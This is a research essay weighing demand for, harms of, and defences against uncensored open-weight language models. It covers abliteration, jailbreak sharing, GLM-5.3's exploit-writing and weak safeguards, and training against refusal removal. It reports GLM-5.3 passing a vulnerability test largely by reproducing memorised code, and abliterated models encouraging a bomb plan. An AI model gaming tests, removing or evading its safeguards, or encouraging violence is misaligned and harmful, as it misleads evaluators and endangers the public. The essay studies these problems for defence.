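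One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It had renamed its two uncensored models, which the researchers took as an attempt to hide where they came from. Its more expensive plans added GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were more capable and still had their safety training.

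## Whether the lobotomy story drives demand

The role-play service charged more for plans that included GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, both with their safety training intact. People who believed that safety training ruins a model would be unlikely customers for those plans. Still, the belief could explain some of the demand for uncensored models if people see refusals as signs of damage and look for modified models, which developers then supply.

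Any of these steps could fail. A user may be tired of refusals without thinking that the model has become stupid. Someone who does think so may switch to another company's chatbot. Developers may remove refusals for reasons that have nothing to do with what users believe. The step with the least evidence is that users believe the model is damaged. Refusals probably push some people towards less restricted models, but it is unclear how many of them think the original model is damaged, or would go back to it if they learned that it wasn't.

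### Reading refusals as damage

Many people have called a chatbot lobotomized after it refused a request, but nobody seems to have measured how common this belief is among people who download uncensored models.

The user who asked ChatGPT to play a demon overlord, and was refused, is an example of how the steps might connect. In *ChatGPT has become incredibly restrictive, to the point it's unusable*, the user complains that moderation has stifled the chatbot's creativity, citing replies that kept opening with "Well, well, well" even at different temperature settings. The user then starts looking for alternatives and asks whether volunteers could pool their computers to train an open model and stop relying on "the whims of corps". But the repetitive openings more likely came from preference training than from moderation, and the refusal alone might have been enough to make this user leave.

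People who jailbreak a model seem to assume that its abilities are intact, since a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and can't restore a lost ability. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The researchers started with the most active posters and asked each one to suggest others. The group included security testers, professors, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

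Most of them did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried about harm, and one wanted people to understand that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Some hoped it would lead to a job, and some liked the attention.

Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors these people used. Most often they described the model as a fortress with guards and walls to get past, and next most often as an object to push around. They also compared it to a vehicle, a deity, a captive, and a cake with morality baked into it. None of the main metaphors described the model as an injured mind. However, the interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, before Microsoft restricted Bing Chat. All the participants had shared their work openly and said they meant no harm, so they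 don't represent everyone who wants an unrestricted model.

Most people who shared jailbreaks did so casually. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared jailbreaks only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 prompts on the chat platform Discord.

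New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. From September 2023 the websites carried at least three quarters of the prompts, but *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked appeared first on Discord.

The 131 "jailbreak communities" that Shen and colleagues describe are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. Many of the prompts resemble ordinary requests for role-play, but role-play was a common way of getting around refusals, so the resemblance is weak evidence of what people wanted from the model.

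### What people want from open models

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. It attributes their interest in open models to "a desire for control, privacy, and unrestricted utility". Members liked the consistency of local models and saw companies' services as opaque and unreliable. Their view resembles one part of the lobotomy story, the complaint that companies quietly change their chatbots, but it is a reason to run any open-weight model, including one that refuses as often as ChatGPT does.

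The same is true of privacy and cost. One member did not want to send code or personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Another used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. Members also liked experimenting without usage fees once they had paid for the hardware, though centralised computing is often more efficient for heavy work. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which people who ran local models reported sharing most kinds of personal data with chatbots more often than other users did. Someone with these motives might still end up with an uncensored model because it was the easiest to install.

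Fiction gives people a more direct reason to want fewer refusals. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace where three of the five authors work. Role-play made up about 52% of the traffic to open-weight models, and programming 15% to 20%. Closed models' share of all role-play traffic fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% in November, while the share of Western open models rose from 22% to 43%.

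Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-players because they have fewer content filters and people can uncensor them. This is a reasonable guess, but the data can't confirm it. The researchers never saw the conversations. A classifier sorted about 0.25% of them by topic, based only on the beginning of each prompt. The sample included only customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The "role-play" category included games, adult content and other creative dialogue. Role-players may also have chosen open models because they were cheaper or easier to customise.

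The traffic is also weak evidence about modified models. Much of it went to releases from established developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and uncensored models were rare on OpenRouter at the time. So the figures mostly show role-players moving from closed models to ordinary open ones. They leave out everything people run at home, where uncensored models are probably more common.

Interest in sexual and violent fiction is probably the strongest alternative to the lobotomy story as an explanation for demand. Erotic role-play was the main business of the commercial websites that Lin and colleagues found. Someone who wants an explicit scene benefits from a model that will write it, whether or not safety training has made models less capable. On GitHub, 10a Labs classified only 92 of 1,643 projects (under 6%) as explicit role-play or storytelling, and most of the role-play projects were small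 and had few followers. But 37% were general-purpose chatbots, which people may use for the same thing.

Another 16% of the projects were cybersecurity tools. Closed models block some legitimate security work, so security workers have reason to want fewer refusals. People quoted in WYSU mention other professional uses, such as catching criminals and helping police simulate terrorist attacks, but nobody estimates how common these are.

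Criminals want fewer refusals too. 10a Labs judged 25% of the GitHub projects to be explicitly malicious, and thought the rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious chatbot services, found vendors who built on uncensored models and advertised the lack of censorship. One vendor described its chatbot's capability as "very similar to ChatGPT 3 without censorship". At least one service ran on an older OpenAI model whose weights were never public, which suggests that vendors cared more about getting answers than about undoing safety training.

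### Why people make uncensored models

Eric Hartford explained why he makes uncensored models in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. But he also calls OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes and thinks public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. By alignment he means safety training and the values and political leanings that a model picks up.

He says ChatGPT reflects American popular culture and has a progressive bias, and that open models trained on its answers inherit both. He thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have their own model. He also argues that safety training blocks legitimate uses. He says a novelist may need characters who rape or murder, that erotic role-play is legal, and that wanting to know how to build a bomb is different from building one.

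Hartford's third reason is ownership. He thinks a model running on his own computer should answer when he asks, just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to. Finally, he argues that people who want to add their own values to a model need one that follows instructions without somebody else's values already built in.

Hartford's whole argument would hold even if safety training did no damage to models' intelligence. His case for fiction is about whether a model is willing to write it, and his case for ownership would be the same if the model that refuses were the smarter one.

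The argument about culture has a different weakness, because a model without refusals still has whatever values its remaining examples teach. Hartford removed refusals and answers he considered biased from his training data. One commenter asked how he would recognise biased answers, and whether he wouldn't just be adding a bias of his own. Another said everyone knew that Hartford just wanted erotic role-play. Hartford had listed that use openly, but the reasons people publish may not be their main ones.

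Hartford also had GPT-4 write a reply to the essay, which he published, because he expected more civility from it than from his human opponents. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford finds some validity on both sides but calls his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

According to the rebuttal, people could use uncensored models to harass others or incite violence, and the comparison with a toaster fails because a toaster can't affect society in the same way. It also raises the question of what happens when an extremist group wants its own model. Hartford then had GPT-4 defend the essay, and its defence was that the law should punish misuse, as it does with cars, rather than restrict the technology. This doesn't fully answer the point about extremists, because Hartford's case for cultural variety supports a model for every group, with no obvious way to exclude any.

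Only one of the objections concerns capability, namely that a model trained without ethical limits might give less accurate answers, which is the reverse of the lobotomy claim. Models' lower TruthfulQA scores after their refusals are removed give this objection some support.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote the automated tool used to make more than half of the new uncensored models in early 2026. In an interview WYSU published, he compares AI models to search engines and says criminals use them because they are "tools". He objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. He is working to keep his tool available in case hosting sites take abliterated models down.

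Weidmann's view doesn't depend on the lobotomy claim either. If anything, his argument about power requires the modified models to be highly capable, since a poor model gives nobody much power. This weakens his argument, because removing refusals doesn't narrow the gap between a small open model and the best closed ones.

The way people promote these models fits the makers' reasons better than it fits the lobotomy story. Fafuła notes that promoters usually say abliteration removes refusal and changes nothing else. If customers mainly wanted lost intelligence back, promoters would probably promise a smarter model. Some model pages may do so, but nobody has counted how many.

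There is direct evidence that suppliers respond to requests. According to 10a Labs, the account that makes the most compressed copies has a public request system with about 3,000 discussions. But a request doesn't show why somebody wants a copy, and easier tools seem to explain well when supply grew. After Weidmann's tool came out, the number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Its users were also more likely to publish again, since only 49% published just one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. Many people may have wanted to make uncensored models for years but lacked the skill.

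### R1 1776

Perplexity's *R1 1776* is a hard case because the refusals Perplexity removed have little to do with safety. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that China's government censors, and named the new model after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Many people who would object to Hartford's models would not object to this one.

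Perplexity's co-founder, Aravind Srinivas, wrote that refusals limited the original model's "utility" and kept the company from using its "powerful reasoning capabilities". He was complaining about the model's willingness to answer and took its capability for granted. To make the new model, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts that had triggered censored replies, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company calls the replacement answers unbiased but did not disclose where it got them, so the commenter's question to Hartford applies here too.

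Srinivas was probably right that the ability was intact. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller DeepSeek model, made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 to reason like R1. Llama answered questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics, but the DeepSeek version refused most of them, often without reasoning first. When the researchers supplied the opening words of its reasoning, it gave a detailed account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Naseh and colleagues found a similar difference between DeepSeek's own models: DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, gave censored replies to only 13% of 10,030 questions that R1 tended to censor. Choosing the questions by R1's behaviour exaggerates the difference, but the later training probably added many of the restrictions.

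Perplexity's changes worked less reliably than the company first thought. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a program that gets a model to list subjects it avoids, checks whether it refuses them, and uses each one to look for more. The compressed version of the model refused questions in ten groups of topics, and the full-quality version answered questions in all ten. The compressed version even declined to explain what happened at Tiananmen Square. This was surprising because compression usually has little effect on refusals. Perplexity used the compressed version in its paid service until April 2025.

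Perplexity reported that R1 1776 reasoned as well as the original, so it didn't claim to have restored any lost intelligence. Microsoft, which made a rival modification of the same model called *MAI-DS-R1*, found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse on a mathematics test in Chinese. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of a set of previously blocked questions, about the same as R1 1776, and scored as well as the original on reasoning.

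Microsoft had also trained its model on 110,000 examples of safety and other refusals, and the model gave fewer harmful answers than either R1 or Perplexity's R1 1776. Undoing political censorship therefore doesn't require giving up safety training. Anyone who objects only to the censorship could use Microsoft's model, but few people seem to have done so. Hugging Face showed 284 downloads in a month for it and 57,030 for R1 1776, though the two counts may come from different months. R1 1776 also came out first and had a more memorable name, so the difference doesn't prove that users disliked the safety training.

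R1 1776 shows that distrust of whoever sets the rules can be enough to make a company remove a model's refusals, even if it doesn't believe the model was damaged. Perplexity distrusted the Chinese government, and Hartford and Weidmann feel the same way about American companies.

### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could start by asking people why they use uncensored models. *PrivacySIM* describes a survey in which 422 people, many of them in Europe, answered questions about whether they ran a local model and why. The data are public, so anyone could count how many mention refusals or poor answers. A better survey would focus on users of uncensored models. It would ask why they got one before asking whether they think the original is damaged, so that the second question doesn't influence their answer to the first. It would also have to be anonymous, since people who use a model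 for pornography may otherwise give privacy as their reason.

Counts of modified models before and after a disliked safety change would show what people do. Other things, such as a new tool or a popular release, can raise the numbers at the same time, so the comparison should include ordinary open models:

effect = change in use of uncensored models − change in use of similar ordinary models

Suppose weekly downloads of uncensored models rose by 30% after a change to ChatGPT, while downloads of ordinary models of the same size rose by 20%. The change could then account for at most the remaining 10 percentage points. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses daily OpenRouter data to study how people switch between models, and the same approach could work here.

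One suitable date is November 6, 2023, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that blocked many known jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested on it succeeded less than 10% of the time. If people turn to uncensored models when they can't get past refusals, use of those models should have risen in the following weeks.

Even a clear rise would show only that refusals drive demand, not that the lobotomy story does. Two events from 2026 could help separate these explanations. Anthropic's change to the default level of reasoning in Claude Code may have made answers worse without adding refusals, while Claude Fable 5's filters blocked requests without changing the model's weights. If people seek uncensored models because they think companies have made chatbots stupid, the Claude Code change should have led some of them to look for one. If only the filters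 did, people probably wanted a model that would answer.

To test more directly whether the lobotomy story drives demand, researchers could tell half of a group of people that a model and its uncensored version score about the same on knowledge and mathematics, then let everyone choose between the two. If the story does drive demand, fewer people in the informed half should choose the uncensored version.

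## How much harm uncensored models add

Some people who use uncensored models will want help with fraud, break-ins or violence. A model's marginal risk is the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, so it depends on which tools the model is compared with. Counting a model's dangerous answers doesn't measure marginal risk, because the same people might have got the same help elsewhere.

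Someone who downloads an uncensored model could have jailbroken the original open-weight model instead. Comparing the uncensored model with the jailbroken original isolates the effect of editing the weights. A comparison with a closed chatbot also includes the effect of publishing the weights, since a company can monitor its own service, filter requests and ban users. A comparison with a search engine includes everything that a language model that doesn't refuse adds. Weidmann compares AI to a search engine, which may be wrong if language models help criminals much more than search engines do. Even then, removing refusals could add little if criminals can already get most of that help with a jailbreak.

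A simple way to write the added harm is

added harm = people who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose a model raises the success rate of 1,000 amateurs from 2% to 3% and that of 50 experts from 60% to 62%. The amateurs carry out ten more successful attacks and the experts one more, though the experts' attack may do far more damage. As mtslive argued in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, Anthropic's Mythos is much more dangerous in an amateur's hands than a weaker open model, but the difference matters less to a state that employs hundreds of hackers. The formula also treats the number of people who try as fixed, but an easy tool may tempt more people to try.

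### GLM-5.3

The best-documented danger comes from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose refusals hardly needed removing. The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests. On September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks.

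On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a working exploit, a program that turns a software flaw into an attack, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to selected defenders because it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

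Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in the result. But other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared GLM-5.3 with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and reported the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

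| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one try per task | 8.34 out of 16 | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three tries | About 9.8 out of 16 | |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | About 8.7 out of 16 | |
| Irregular | Attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

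ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An exploit gets all 16 points if it makes V8 run code the attacker chooses. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved this for seven of the flaws. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679.

These scores don't mean that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser, because the test runs V8 alone, without the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised part of Chrome from reaching the rest of the computer. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen analyses of them, or finished exploits, during training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related test in which researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the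 successful runs they examined. Recognising a change in familiar code may not help much with a program the model has never seen.

A low score can be misleading too. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, less than GLM-5.2. The logs showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks it had never submitted anything to the grading tool. After the testers changed three settings that controlled how the software handled the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34. An attacker with the weights can take as long as needed to find and make the same kind of adjustment.

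### Getting past weak safeguards

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular needed no such techniques because the official, unedited model refused none of its offensive tasks.

Safeguards this weak leave little for weight editing to add. Even at the low end of Anthropic's range, an attacker can try again. If each try had an independent 64% chance, at least one of three would succeed with a probability of

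1 − 0.36³ = 0.95

Real attempts aren't independent, because a technique that fails once on a request may keep failing, but the attacker can also switch techniques. The edited models in earlier studies answered roughly 70% to 80% of harmful prompts. Those studies used different prompts, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think editing would work better than a simple jailbreak on GLM-5.3.

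Other recent open-weight models are similar. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, although it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, but the testers got around this by asking again. Criminals seem to have noticed these weaknesses, since Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes talk on Russian-language forums about how easy GLM-5.2 is to jailbreak.

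Editing could still help with long attacks, where one refusal can stop the whole chain, or when the only jailbreak that works is so elaborate that it worsens the answers. It should also make more difference to a model that refuses firmly. Sokhansanj found large increases in compliance but tested mostly plain requests. The results therefore measure what editing adds over just asking, which is probably more than it adds over a good jailbreak.

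Most uncensored models are also far too small to do what GLM-5.3 does. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 160 gigabytes, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. A criminal organisation can rent or buy the hardware to run it, but a teenager with an abliterated model on a laptop has a much weaker tool, and GLM-5.3's test results are almost no guide to what that tool can do.

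### How far open models trail closed ones

For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the value of an open model depends on how capable it is compared with the closed one. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

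AISI measured the gap by matching each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2, in a simulated break-in to a company network that has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the break-in weaker evidence because it used only a small number of such simulations. Each run of the break-in cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

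These tests came before GLM-5.3, which CAISI places about four months behind the leading US models. That fits Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August. But this gap is an average, and it can vary widely between tasks and models. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on the same simulated break-in. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never ran arbitrary code, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

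The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. Completing the simulated attack therefore suggests that a model could attack a small, poorly defended company once someone had given it a way in, but not that it could attack a well-defended one.

The gap also gives defenders time. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had an open model that could build exploits about as well. This helps only people who install the fixes, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 doesn't need to find new vulnerabilities to target someone still running last year's browser.

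### Attacks without a known model

Nathan Lambert made the main argument against alarm in October 2026. He pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, even though its weights had been available for weeks. If the model made serious attacks much easier, one might expect some sign of it.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity, and why security experts talked about recent events so differently from AI experts. Five days later, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, prompted by "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities. He describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals after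 a suspected theft of billions, but Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because thieves have always targeted it.

None of these events is known to have involved an open-weight model. A disclosure may be good news, since defenders also use AI to find flaws before criminals do. No serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 seems to have followed in November.

Some reports describe attackers using open AI systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the security company Dream's finding that open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This was before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the case doesn't establish that open weights mattered. Japan's AI Safety Institute also mentions attackers who installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines.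 This is better evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the attackers needed them or that anyone had removed the models' refusals.

Joshua Saxe expects much more harm, arguing in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run models could change the whole criminal economy, with small groups managing teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them. Saxe's examples come from Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used AI agents. Those attackers used Claude, a closed model, so they didn't need open weights. Their attacks are well documented because Anthropic could see what they were doing.

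When someone runs a model on a private machine, no one else, including the developer, sees the conversation. If the model writes malware, a victim may find the program but usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model did. Any list of known cases will therefore overrepresent closed models.

How much the lack of cases proves depends on how often investigators could identify the model. Suppose they could do so in 5% of attacks. After 20 attacks, the chance that they had identified it in none would be

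0.95²⁰ = 0.36

With 200 attacks, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. So if 5% is roughly right, Lambert's observation is strong evidence against hundreds of serious attacks but only weak evidence against a dozen or two. Nobody knows the true figure, and it may be much lower.

### Fraud, extremism and sexual abuse material

Fraud needs less capability than hacking, so a small uncensored model may be good enough. The criminal chatbots in *Malla* are direct evidence that vendors build on uncensored models, though some didn't need to. The study can't show how many people were cheated as a result, or how many of them a scammer would have cheated anyway.

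WYSU's report, produced by NPR, describes a cybercrime forum user who asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended Weidmann's tool. The exchange shows that criminals know about abliteration, but not that anyone followed the advice. A scam script is easy to disguise as an ordinary customer-service script, so the main advantage of abliteration over a jailbreak may be convenience. That convenience still matters if it lets a scammer produce thousands of different scripts without a refusal.

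The same report includes a more alarming case. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research what explosives would destroy Trump Tower. If the claim is true, at least one terrorist sympathiser looked for a model that wouldn't refuse. But the claim may have been a boast, and the report doesn't identify the model or say whether its answer was right. It also doesn't establish that the person intended to act, or couldn't have found as much with a search engine.

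Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the encouragement uncensored models give than the information they provide. Hunter described abliterated models that responded to a plan to build a bomb with "Oh, what a great idea", and fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Search engines don't give this encouragement, so comparing uncensored models to them misses part of the risk. The cheerful tone probably comes from the original model's training as an assistant, which abliteration leaves in place. No one knows how often it pushes people towards violence, and people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards on to plan mass violence, according to the report that quotes Hunter.

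People have also used popular chatbots with safeguards to generate deepfake sexual abuse images of children, so this crime does not require an edited model, though editing could make it easier. These cases are poor evidence about uncensored language models, because the pictures come from image generators, which have their own safeguards. A language model could instead write sexual text about children, or messages meant to win a child's trust.

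For these crimes, privacy may matter more than the quality of the answers. A company that detects such requests can ban the user and tell the police, which it can't do when the model runs on someone's home computer. This privacy comes from the open weights, but an offender whose model refuses has to remove the refusals to benefit from it. Several users on X say they have used abliterated models to generate pornography, but this alone is not evidence of abuse, since pornography involving only adults is legal in many countries.

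### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many researchers worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial is better evidence than a quiz about dangerous germs because it tests whether people can do the work, not just whether a model can answer correctly. Written instructions don't give a beginner steady hands or the ability to notice that a culture is contaminated. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Suppose it had two groups of equal size, and AI raised the success rate on some task from 50% to 60%. A trial of this size would detect that difference only about a quarter of the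 time.

The models are also more than a year old. The result may not apply to trained biologists, who could make better use of good advice. The trial did not compare a model edited to remove refusals with the original. If AI help adds little for novices, removing refusals can't add much for them either, but newer models may help more.

The harm an uncensored model adds also depends on the original model's safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable US models, so an edit would remove fewer obstacles from it than from a model that refuses most such questions.

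### What legitimate users gain

The same comparisons apply to benefits. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions and reaching some datasets and credentials. The company urgently needed a model that wouldn't refuse to help. As *when guardrails go wrong* recounts, it tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercial model, which refused on safety grounds. It used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials or other sensitive data to another company.

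This is strong evidence that an open model with few refusals can help defenders, but weaker evidence for removing refusals, because GLM-5.2 did the job as released. When a model's safeguards are already weak, both attackers and defenders gain less from editing it. Security testers gain more from an edited model if the original refuses their work and they can't get vetted access to a closed one.

People who study or filter harmful content also need models that will write it. A company that wants to detect threats or scams needs many examples, and using real ones can expose victims' private information. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench with help from a lightly restricted model. An edited model can serve the same purpose, and a more capable one may write more convincing examples.

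A search engine can't replace an uncensored model for writing fiction, and a jailbreak can be a nuisance if the writer has to maintain it through a long story. An uncensored model can write a murderer's dialogue without apologizing for it. Many writers may not need one, since ordinary open models already handle a large share of role-play traffic, but those who write about abuse or extreme violence are more likely to get refusals.

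A doctor may need to ask a model about lethal doses or sexual injuries, and running the model on a private machine also protects patients' records. But models edited to remove refusals do worse on TruthfulQA, so they may be more likely to repeat health myths. A patient might not notice such an error, though a doctor probably would. Some unedited models refuse far less often than others, so switching to one of those may be better than using an edited model.

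When people use models privately, these benefits are as hard to observe as crimes. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers has no reason to announce it, and a novelist's drafts are private. 10a Labs' count of malicious and security projects on GitHub gives a rough idea of what programmers intend, but it doesn't measure harm or benefit, because a malicious project may have no users and a single security tool may protect thousands of companies.

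## Whether refusals can be made to survive release

Developers can't stop people from editing an open-weight model, so some researchers are trying to limit what an edit achieves. Developers can train the model so that its refusals are harder to remove, or keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data so that removing the refusals matters less. Keeping dangerous knowledge out has held up better in tests so far, but mainly for biology.

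### Making refusal harder to edit out

Abliteration works well because refusal in many models depends largely on one direction in the activations. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this is partly because models usually refuse with the same short apology, whatever the request. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with much longer refusals, which explain the subject neutrally, decline to help, and then give an ethical reason. They also included 5,711 ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities. They then abliterated the models and asked them 550 harmful questions.

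| Model | Refusals after abliteration, ordinary version | Refusals after abliteration, trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The new training lowered the models' MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then lowered the Llama model's score by another 4.6 points and the smallest Qwen model's by 5.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the ordinary versions. One would expect these larger losses if refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities, and they might discourage some people from editing. But the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and the edit removed a single direction. Newer tools can remove several directions, or work without calculating one.

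Varying the opening words of refusals in training may also make them harder to remove. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), removing a direction lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points in a model trained with 8 openings, but by up to only 37.5 points in one trained with 16.

Another defence trains the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is missing. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly removed the direction during training while rewarding refusals of harmful requests. After training, they removed it again and tested the models on 400 harmful requests. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, down from 53.3% without the defence. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% for a Mistral model and from 92.8% to 18.8% for a Gemma model. Training Llama on the same examples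 without removing the direction left the rate at 50.8%, so the examples alone don't explain the improvement.

Llama's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2. The original model, with its refusal direction intact, also answered 10.4% of the harmful requests, so the protected model did about as well with the direction removed. But Yu and colleagues tested the models with nearly the same intervention they had used in training. They also removed the direction while the models ran instead of permanently editing the weights, so the result may not carry over to the files people download.

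*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach, removing the direction at random during training so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. According to Young, this cut attack success by about 95%.

A developer can also try to hide the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edited models' weights to obscure it and then abliterated the models. Llama-3-8B's refusal score was only 2.16 points higher than without the defence. Gemma-2-9B's was 14.7 points higher, but the defence impaired its other abilities more than Llama's. Gemma's rate of harmful answers also stayed close to the undefended model's, so it is unclear how much safer the extra refusals made it.

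Young describes a more successful version that plants decoy directions. This version cut the success rate of one automated edit on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. A different kind of decoy lets people remove the refusals, but most of the edited model's answers to hazardous requests are then false. That might hinder a poisoner, but it could also mislead a toxicologist who edited the model for legitimate work.

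### Resisting harmful fine-tuning

People can also remove refusals by training a model further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method meant to prevent this, called tamper-resistant training. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and measuring how harmful it becomes. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the program minimises

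harmfulness after a simulated attack + λ × damage to ordinary abilities

where λ sets how much the ordinary abilities count.

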